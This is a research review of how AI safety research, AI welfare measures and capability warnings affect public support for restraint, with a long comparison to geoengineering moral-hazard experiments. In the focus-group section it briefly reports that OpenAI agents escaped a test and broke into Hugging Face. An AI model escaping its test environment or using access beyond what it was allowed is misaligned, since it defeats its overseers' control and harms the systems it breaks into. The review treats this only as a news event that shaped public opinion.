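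Greater acceptance is a mistake when it exceeds what the protection justifies. Respondents had to guess how well the safeguards worked and whether anyone had tested them, because the scenario left this out. In a better experiment, one group would read that the safeguards prevent nearly all painful experiences and another that they prevent one in ten. If both groups supported the project equally, people would be reacting to the mere existence of a safeguard.

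A safeguard can also make people more accepting of risks it does not reduce. Protecting a model from pain does not make it less dangerous to people, but the question asked about the project as a whole. A filter that makes a model refuse requests for malicious software does not stop anyone from stealing the model. An experiment could check for this error by asking people about each risk separately, before and after they read about the safeguard. They would be making the error if reading about the filter made them less worried about theft.

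Even if people judge each project correctly, they could accept so many more projects that total harm rises. A survey about one project cannot detect this form of risk compensation.

### Does research on AI welfare send the wrong message?

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, objects to protecting AI systems for their own sake. In an August 2025 blog post quoted by Willison, he wrote that his central worry was that many people would believe so strongly in the illusion of conscious AI that they would campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship. He wants companies to build AI that minimises signs of consciousness and never claims to suffer.

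Suleyman gives more reasons in an article that the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) republished. Some academics argue that people have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Suleyman calls applying this principle "premature and dangerous". He thinks it would feed susceptible people's delusions and complicate existing struggles for rights by adding a huge new category of rights holders.

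Suleyman has objected both to applying a principle and to investigating whether AI systems can suffer, though someone could accept the first objection and still welcome the investigation. According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief says only biological beings can be conscious*, he told CNBC that whether AI can be conscious was the wrong question, and said, "I don't think that is work that people should be doing."

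This criticism applies most obviously to Anthropic. It started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and a few days before Suleyman's post it let its Claude model end some conversations, mainly for the model's own sake. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* describes the company as normalising the idea of model welfare, although Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models are conscious and presents the measures as low-cost precautions. Readers might take such precautions as a sign that the company knows more than it says about whether its models are conscious, but this is a guess, and eWeek's description is not evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

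Suleyman fears that welfare research will signal to people that AI systems are conscious, whereas the usual worry is that safety research signals that a capability is acceptable to build. Some people persuaded by the welfare research might demand rights for the systems, as Suleyman expects. Others might conclude that nobody should build them, in which case the research would encourage restraint. Dreksler and colleagues asked all participants to imagine that they already believed the model might have subjective experience, so their experiment cannot show which reaction is more common.

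The defenders mainly argue that the question should not be put off. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of being conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies therefore have a responsibility to start preparing. Robert Long, who founded the AI welfare research group Eleos, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that people are especially bad at caring when they can make a lot of money by not caring. If he is right, leaving the question alone would let commercial pressure determine the answer by default.

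Larissa Schiavo, who leads communications at Eleos, replied more directly. AI News' *Microsoft AI chief says it's dangerous to study AI consciousness* (2025) quotes her as saying that Suleyman's post neglects the fact that "you can be worried about multiple things at the same time". This answers the complaint that AI welfare draws concern away from people, but not his claim that the research feeds delusions, which could be true even if researchers worry about other things too.

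The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino share part of Suleyman's concern. They argue that believing AI is conscious could interfere with making capable systems safe, and they recommend building more tool-like AI, at least for now. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a response sympathetic to AI welfare, accepts that the belief carries risks but points out that unwavering confidence does too. It also describes their recommendation as a chance for people working on AI safety to form a coalition with people who want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems. Such a coalition would count against the view that welfare research simply makes conscious AI seem acceptable, since some of the people most concerned about welfare would be asking companies not to build it.

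Both camps have interests in the outcome. Rules protecting AI systems would be expensive for Microsoft, and one of Long's co-authors lists an affiliation with Anthropic. An experiment would be more useful than further argument about motives. One group would read about a company's welfare research and another about an unrelated project at the same company. Both groups would then say how likely current AI is to be conscious and whether anyone should build systems that might be. Reading about the welfare research should raise estimates of consciousness if Suleyman is right, and raise support for building such systems if the research signals that building them is acceptable.

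### Do safety assurances raise trust?

Much of the research on public reactions to AI measures trust, which is less specific than support for a particular project. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, finds that people who are familiar with AI tend to trust it more. People also trust systems more when they see them as transparent, reliable and fair. In one study from the United Arab Emirates, explainability predicted trust among both students and the wider public.

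This is weak evidence that publishing safety tests raises trust. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it and so become familiar with it. People who trust others also tend to trust AI, and a developer's publications are unlikely to change how much people trust each other. Publishing a serious flaw can also make a company look more open but its model less reliable. According to the review, Nordic governments make public trust an explicit aim of their AI policies and pursue it through communication and transparency, but how much this improves perceptions depends on the context.

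It may also matter who reports a risk. Zhang (2026), in the dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about either a visible or an invisible AI risk. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading, and also rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI.

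The dataset's description explains this design but does not report the results. The comparison between scientists and AI companies would be especially useful because developers publish so much of the research on their own models. If people discount a company's warnings as marketing, the same finding could have a different effect when a university publishes it. But with about 53 people in each of the 12 groups, the experiment could easily miss a subtle difference between sources. All 12 groups read about a risk and none read about a safeguard, so the experiment can test how a warning affects trust but not whether an assurance restores it.

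## Do warnings about dangerous capabilities draw public attention away from restraint?

Critics who call warnings about AI a distraction make two complaints. One is that talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The other is that the warnings get people thinking about how to manage dangerous AI instead of whether to slow or limit it. A reader might stay just as worried about biased hiring software but stop asking whether a company should build its next model at all. Three large experiments have measured how these warnings affect concern about present harms, but there is much less evidence about how they affect support for restraint.

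### Concern about present harms

The complaint about present harms became prominent in 2023, when world leaders began discussing whether AI threatened humanity's survival. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments that tested the idea on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI catastrophe, another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the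 style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed each rating compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means the experiment did not use that rating.

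| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of present harms, and in the February experiment they raised one. The only hint of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

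In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. The alarming news of 2026 does not seem to have changed that ordering. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which is a dangerous capability and was by then also a present harm.

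Concern about at least one present harm grew as warnings about dangerous capabilities got louder. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the share of Democrats who told the Associated Press they were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. This suggests that the warnings did not strongly crowd out concern about that harm. But companies were also building many more data centres, so concern might have risen even faster without the warnings.

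The experiments are limited as evidence about safety research. They tested headlines, whereas a research paper usually includes evidence and often proposes a remedy. Participants also read the headlines only once and answered in the same survey, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of months of news coverage.

People using a rating scale can also give both kinds of harm an 8 out of 10, but a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but argues that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI already make documented harms less visible.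 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Support for slowing down

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI governance and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers would be direct evidence of support for restraint, but the article's main text discusses only capability, likelihood and impact.

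A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford comes closer to answering this question. The student, who posted the results online as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One covered only the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from a fearful tone to a hopeful one.

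The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, increasing the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the three groups did not differ significantly. Johanna attributes the higher support at least partly to readers finding the hopeful article more credible and thinking that regulation would work.

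However, the frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less.

The warning without a remedy did the most for restraint, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings distracted from it. The hopeful article seems to have built more support for rules than for a pause, which is roughly the displacement that critics worry about. That result is more awkward for safety researchers, because many of them publish similar work that describes a danger and says people are working on it.

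That reading needs several qualifications. Hopeful readers may support a pause less than frightened ones but still more than people who read nothing. Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions, so people who already opposed a pause may have found the articles more hopeful. One reader pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Johanna also asks for caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

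### Which warnings do people respond to?

A warning can draw attention away from restraint only if it holds people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think that warnings of extinction mostly fail to do so. Their organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press governments for rules on AI, and they were looking for the messages most likely to achieve this.

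In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. In the resulting ranking, jobs came top, children also did well, and extinction came last. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to most research on dangerous capabilities, had modest appeal.

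This method compares messages only with each other, so the extinction messages might have persuaded many people and still come last because the others persuaded more. With only three messages per theme, the exact wording also matters. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Still, extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, which suggests that its low rank was not due to chance.

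If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, extinction warnings are unlikely to crowd out the public's other concerns, but campaigners who use them could have spent the same money and airtime on a message that worked. Even a compelling message may not produce action. In the focus groups run alongside the test, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

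Real events may change which warnings work. The firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), names no client and gives the purpose as understanding how people react to messages on AI risk. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

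For August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. The result still makes sense, because participants in July could dismiss a prediction as conjecture, which is harder to do with something that has already happened. A published demonstration of a dangerous capability is probably harder to dismiss than a prediction but easier to dismiss than a real incident.

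Participants in the July groups supported all six regulations presented to them, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. None of the six was a pause, so the results can't show whether participants would have preferred one. A campaign that always ends its warning with a list of safeguards may steer its audience towards those measures without anyone noticing.

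Longer exposure can have a large effect on people who are willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and answered right after hearing the case, so the wider public would probably respond less strongly.

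### What can opinion polls add?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted the government to control AI more tightly. In an Associated Press-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. According to the summary of International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), over 90% consider guardrails for AI very or somewhat important.

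Support for firmer restraint depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, found in 2025 that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 48% favoured a pause. The difference is more likely to come from the wording than from a sharp fall in support during a year of frightening news. The institute's question included proof of safety, which is hard to object to, while Politico's offered the alternative of continuing for the sake of AI's benefits.

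Polls on slowing down AI have the same problem. In an August 2023 survey for the campaign group AIPI, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Another 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Among those who took a side, about 81% favoured slowing down, so the two polls may not disagree.

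Wording also affects how frightened the public looks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the more worried answers to Politico's survey of 2,064 adults, which the research firm Public First conducted. In that survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Excluding those who chose "moderate" leaves 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll.

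These polls don't suggest that people see safeguards as a substitute for restraint. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, which means many of them must also have supported the pause. Many may want something in between. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

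But these polls can't show that publishing safety research caused the demand for rules. During the same months, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, company heads called for a slowdown, and residents fought the construction of data centres. Many Americans were unhappy with AI before any of this. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives.

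It is also unclear how much of the research reaches the public. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, but a month earlier most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. People may know what a chief executive said about AI but not know about the tests behind it.

Polls that repeat a question are more useful because the wording stays the same. Reuters/Ipsos asked voters in August 2025 and again in early October 2026 whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The announcement of Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed it all came between the two polls. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% agreed in 2026, roughly the same share as in 2025.

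If the disclosures had greatly increased the number of people who believe this, the second poll should have shown it. Some people may have become more certain without changing their answer, and reassuring news could have offset part of the effect. But if a summer of break-ins and pauses barely changed the total, a single technical paper is unlikely to change it much. Answers to a second repeated question also changed little. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, but the later poll had about 1,300 respondents, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

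### Are the warnings publicity?

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who sell AI, which makes critics suspicious. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that the more powerful and dangerous AI sounds, the easier it is to believe that only a handful of firms can develop it safely. That belief helps those firms raise money, though the message is frightening to consumers. If the public came to believe it too, people might entrust dangerous AI to whichever company sounded most responsible instead of asking that company to stop.

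So far most Americans do not seem to think that AI leaders' warnings of existential risk are a marketing stunt. In the Politico poll, 26% said they were. Landymore concludes that the public largely believes what the leaders say, but the figure does not show this, because people who did not choose that answer may have been unsure or suspected some other motive. People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk calling AI a greater danger than nuclear warheads, the warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

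Other surveys find the same distrust. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. If companies hoped their warnings would make the public trust them to handle AI safely, the warnings have not worked very well.

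Distrust of business does not fully explain who rejects the warnings. In the July focus groups, the participants unmoved by the executives were conservatives, yet Gallup finds that Republicans trust businesses' use of AI more than other political groups do. These participants may have doubted the prediction more than the people making it. The Hugging Face story avoided both problems. It described a real event, and it was hard to mistake for an advertisement because it embarrassed the company responsible.

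A self-serving warning can also be true, and a company that issues one for publicity may still increase demand for rules it would rather avoid. Zhang's experiment on who reports a risk measured trust. Repeating it with a question about whether the developer should be allowed to continue would show whether the messenger also affects support for restraint. Investors would need a separate study, because they could respond to the same warning by funding more development.

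## What do experiments on geoengineering research show?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by releasing tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It could reduce warming fairly cheaply, but greenhouse gases would stay in the air and the side effects might be serious.

Critics have feared for years that people who learn about geoengineering will care less about cutting emissions. Researchers call this moral hazard, a term from insurance that several of them think fits badly. The fear closely resembles the worry that safety research will weaken the case for restraint over AI. Several teams have directly tested whether learning about geoengineering has this effect.

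### Reading about the remedy

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran one of the most careful tests, reported in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. In March 2022 they gave 2,284 Americans three short texts each. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, which helped hide the purpose of the study. The remaining text, assigned at random, was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism.

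Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and they could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity. They also saw links to real petitions, one of them on climate change, and answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans. The last column of the table shows how large an effect, in either direction, the experiment could rule out when comparing the geoengineering text with the one on racism.

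| Outcome | Racism text | Emissions text | Geoengineering text | Effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 5 points |
| Average gift to it | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p | 1.3p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 6 points |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.21 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 0.20 |

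The geoengineering text made no significant difference to any of the five outcomes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that moral hazard is either absent or negligibly small. "Negligibly" is slightly too strong, because the experiment rules out a collapse in support but not a modest decline. Only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 percentage points would have meant losing a third of the donors.

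The bottom row also shows that people who read about geoengineering had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions than people who read about cutting emissions, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as moral hazard, because the geoengineering readers were no less willing to cut emissions than people who had read nothing about the climate. They are right if the question is whether the text does harm by itself. But if a newspaper runs an article on geoengineering instead of one on emissions, the relevant comparison is between the first two groups, and it suggests some displacement of attention. That comparison was unplanned and found a difference on only one of five outcomes, so it needs to be replicated.

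A survey experiment in April 2024 gave 2,509 US residents a message about releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, a message about replacing fossil fuels, both messages or neither. The geoengineering message described benefits and risks and left readers to decide whether the technology would replace emissions cuts or add to them. Afterwards, people rated eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. Average support did not fall. It was about a twentieth of a standard deviation higher among people who read both messages than among those who read neither, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

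About 70% of those who read about geoengineering later recognised it as something that experts consider promising, against 20% of the rest, so people had taken the message in. Reading about it also made them more likely to think that failing to cut emissions now would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies (by about 0.2 standard deviations), and less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts (by about 0.14). The message seems to have made climate change look like a harder problem without changing what people wanted governments to do about it.

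Some earlier studies found that learning about geoengineering increases support for cutting emissions. In a German experiment with about 650 people, those who read about it became more willing to pay for carbon offsets. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) think that participants disliked geoengineering so much that they would pay to keep policymakers from using it.

### Facebook posts

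The largest test is reported in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022), by Christine Merk, who had also worked on the German study, and the climate economist Gernot Wagner. They paid for about 340,000 people to see posts from a large American environmental group, then counted how many "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

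In the first of the three experiments, some posts asked whether solar geoengineering could help with climate change, and matching posts asked the same about clean technology. Different versions presented the technology as part of rational policy, part of sensible policy or a possible quick fix. Mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference in any version.

A fourth, much more aggressive version showed a picture of Republican politicians as "madmen" and called geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action". Among people interested in the environment, conservatives were 0.61 percentage points more likely to like the page after this post than after a matching post that left out geoengineering, while liberals were 0.74 points less likely to. Merk and Wagner attribute the difference mainly to the matching post, which attacked the oil industry more directly and so appealed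 to liberals and put conservatives off.

The second experiment, on newsletter sign-ups, is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after a post about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.32% after posts about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Moderates also signed up less often after those posts, while the drop among conservatives was small enough to be chance.

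Merk and Wagner do not treat this as moral hazard, because they expected moral hazard to show up as extra interest in posts that offered geoengineering as a substitute for emissions cuts. That reasoning fits those posts, which asked people to support work on geoengineering. But posts that told readers not to let geoengineering distract them, and asked for help with reducing emissions, also drew fewer sign-ups. Mentioning geoengineering may have reduced interest in the group's main work, or the posts that mentioned it may just have been longer and more confusing. When Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask about 82,000 people for likes, the results were mixed. Moderates, for instance, liked the page more often after the warning about solar geoengineering (3.56%) than after the ordinary emissions post (2.55%).

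The study was large, but liking a page takes a second and is weak evidence of how someone will vote. Facebook's advertising system also influenced who saw each post, although Merk and Wagner limited this in part of the first experiment by dividing the audience into 48 groups. Independent replications would be valuable because Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, which Wagner co-directed, paid for some of the work.

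### When the description is optimistic

The clearest evidence of moral hazard comes from a 2019 American experiment that varied how promising a text made geoengineering sound. When the text presented it as a major solution, both conservatives and non-conservatives became less worried about climate change and less supportive of cutting emissions. The effect was weaker when the text called geoengineering a small part of the answer.

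This is compatible with the later experiments, which mostly used balanced texts, but it limits what we can learn from them, because people don't always get balanced texts. For example, Andrews and colleagues quote the headline claim that carbon capture "could save the planet". An experiment that uses a careful paragraph about risks and benefits may therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary news coverage.

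In the 2019 experiment, a text that made geoengineering sound disastrous led people to see it as riskier, but it too lowered their support for cutting emissions. This complicates the idea that fear of geoengineering drives people towards emissions cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo summarise the experiment as finding that support fell whatever the description, by varying amounts.

Researchers who compared five earlier experiments suspect that much of the disagreement between studies comes from their methods. They checked whether each experiment hid its purpose, allowed for the effect of simply thinking about the climate, and measured behaviour as well as opinions. None did all three, but those that did two were more likely to find no moral hazard. This is some reason to give the null results more weight, though five studies are too few to settle the matter.

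### Games with real money

In all these experiments, people react to a text on their own, but a country deciding how far to cut its emissions must also consider what other countries will do. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players had to consider what others would do. The 120 students who took part played in groups of three and earned about $21 each.

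In every round, each player had 100 units of game money and could invest some or all of it in protecting the group from a coming disaster. Investing represented cutting emissions. The group did best if everyone invested everything, but each player was better off letting the others pay. After five rounds, some players also got the option of geoengineering, which they could use after seeing how much the group had invested. It was free and reduced the damage but could not eliminate it. Different levels of geoengineering suited different players, and the highest level anyone chose applied to everyone.

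Players in the two versions invested almost the same amount in the first five rounds, about 48 units. Over the next ten rounds, players with the geoengineering option invested an average of 41 units, and players without it invested 32.6. Investment fell in both versions, as it usually does in such games, so the option slowed the decline in cooperation.

Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared others would choose too much geoengineering. Groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them, usually because the player who liked it most had chosen the amount. A player worried about this could invest more in protection to reduce the need for geoengineering. This gives people a selfish reason to cut emissions, which text-based experiments would not detect. However, the players were students at one university who could not talk to each other, whereas governments can negotiate.

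### Expecting other people to slacken

Andrews and colleagues added a decision-maker to a similar game. Four "citizens" had 100 tokens each and would lose everything unless they contributed a total of 160. A fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 tokens at stake but could not contribute, and could only decide whether to use geoengineering, which was free and had no side effects. If it worked, it prevented the disaster, and if it failed, it changed nothing for the citizens.

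The policymaker knew the chance of success, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, and they contributed about the same amount whether or not it had been used. In a second version, some citizens were not told the possible chances of success, so they could be as hopeful as they liked, but they also contributed about 50 tokens on average. A group of citizens who never heard of geoengineering contributed very slightly more.

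Every policymaker should have used geoengineering, since it could only help. When it had a 90% chance of success, 99% of policymakers used it, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), the journal article on the first version, concludes that policymakers held back because they expected the citizens to put less effort into mitigation.

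Even a slight suspicion that citizens will relax can be enough to make a policymaker reject geoengineering that is unlikely to work. Suppose the policymaker thinks the citizens have an 80% chance of preventing the disaster themselves. Geoengineering with a 10% chance of success raises the overall chance to 82% if they try as hard as before. But if the policymaker expects them to relax a little, lowering their own chance to 75%, the overall chance is 77.5%, which is worse than the 80% without geoengineering. If geoengineering has a 90% chance of success, the same drop in effort hardly matters, because the group would still be safe 97.5% of the time.

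The pattern fits this explanation well, but it might also reflect a simpler feeling that something with a 10% chance of working is not worth bothering with, even for free. The participants who played policymakers were recruited online, so the game is better evidence of how such a belief can affect a decision than of how many real officials hold it.

Outside the laboratory, the fear that geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts does seem to influence research. Cherry and colleagues quote Wagner, who describes a long-standing, self-imposed near-moratorium on solar geoengineering research. When the US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme costing $100 million to $200 million, many scientists objected, and this fear was one of their leading concerns. If the fear is wrong, the world has lost knowledge it could have used. The same loss could occur if AI researchers withhold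 a safeguard because they expect others to grow careless.

### Do governments and firms respond differently?

A minister who delays a carbon tax, or an energy company that lobbies against one, can have a large effect on emissions even if public opinion doesn't change, whereas a single citizen who stops supporting emissions cuts has very little. Researchers who want to include decisions by governments and companies often use the term "mitigation deterrence", which covers any way a remedy delays or reduces emissions cuts.

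Corry (2025) raised this objection to the April 2024 experiment on an email list about geoengineering, complaining that studies of individual opinion tend to ignore the work on deterrence. In a passage that MacCracken (2025) quotes, he called it a "huge leap" to infer from such results that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, since public opinion may not decide whether emissions cuts go ahead. He would rather ask what kinds of research should happen, and under what conditions, than stop all of it.

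Researchers who found little moral hazard accept much of this. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say their results may matter less to readers who care mainly about decision-makers, but add that politicians partly depend on public opinion. Wagner goes further, saying in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on his website, predicts that such interests will surely use geoengineering as another excuse to do too little. In *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, Gunderson (2019) also asks whose interests are served by presenting geoengineering as a fallback.

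These accounts of incentives are plausible, but they are not measurements. Some indirect evidence suggests that planners can come to rely on a remedy early. According to Andrews and colleagues, every path that the UN's climate panel describes for avoiding catastrophic change requires removing carbon from the air, and some of the methods are still unproven at that scale. This reliance did not require a shift in public opinion. However, planners may have included carbon removal because emissions cuts had already fallen short, in which case the prospect of removal did not deter those cuts.

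Better data might not resolve this. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, citing a 2016 paper by the deterrence researcher Duncan McLaren, points out that even in retrospect it would be hard to tell whether geoengineering had led to smaller emissions cuts, because nobody can observe the same world without it. The same problem arose with adaptation, such as building sea walls: governments pay far more attention to adaptation than they used to, and nobody knows whether they would otherwise have cut emissions more.

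A little evidence suggests that experts differ from the public, though not in the direction critics fear. Merk and Wagner mention a survey in which ordinary people's answers showed moral hazard and climate engineering experts' answers did not. But this result may not apply to the people whose profits or re-election depend on a technology, who are a different group from the experts on it.

### What carries over to AI

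The geoengineering experiments are mainly evidence about the public. They make it less likely that a balanced report on AI safeguards would noticeably weaken support for restraint, which agrees with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which news of safeguards did not significantly raise support for a project. But many people are alarmed by the idea of scientists spraying particles into the sky, and that alarm may be why some became keener on cutting emissions. A paper about an AI safeguard, such as a filter or an outside audit, may not provoke the same reaction, because the safeguard sounds harmless and the frightening part of AI safety research is usually the capability.

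The findings from the games apply less well to AI. In Cherry and colleagues' game, a player who feared someone else's geoengineering could make it less necessary by investing in protection. A cautious AI developer has no such option. If it holds back, its rivals have as much reason to continue as before, and perhaps more, because they could take its customers.

Far fewer people also make the decisions about AI. Emissions depend on billions of consumers and nearly 200 governments, so it makes sense to study how the average citizen reacts. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A survey of thousands of Americans could find no effect even if one company's board decided to go ahead with development after reading the same paper.

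AI developers profit from the capability itself, whereas solar geoengineering has only begun to attract for-profit investment. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group opposed to the technology, describes Stardust Solutions, a start-up founded in 2023 that completed the field's largest funding round so far and planned outdoor trials from 2026. For most people in the climate debate, though, the financial temptation is to avoid the cost of cutting emissions. An oil company is a closer match for an AI developer, because it earns money from the risky activity and benefits if people believe a remedy is coming.

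Oil companies usually have to cite other people's research on geoengineering, but AI developers can often cite their own safety research and choose how promising to make a safeguard sound. The 2019 experiment suggests that this choice matters a good deal, because only the optimistic description made readers worry less.

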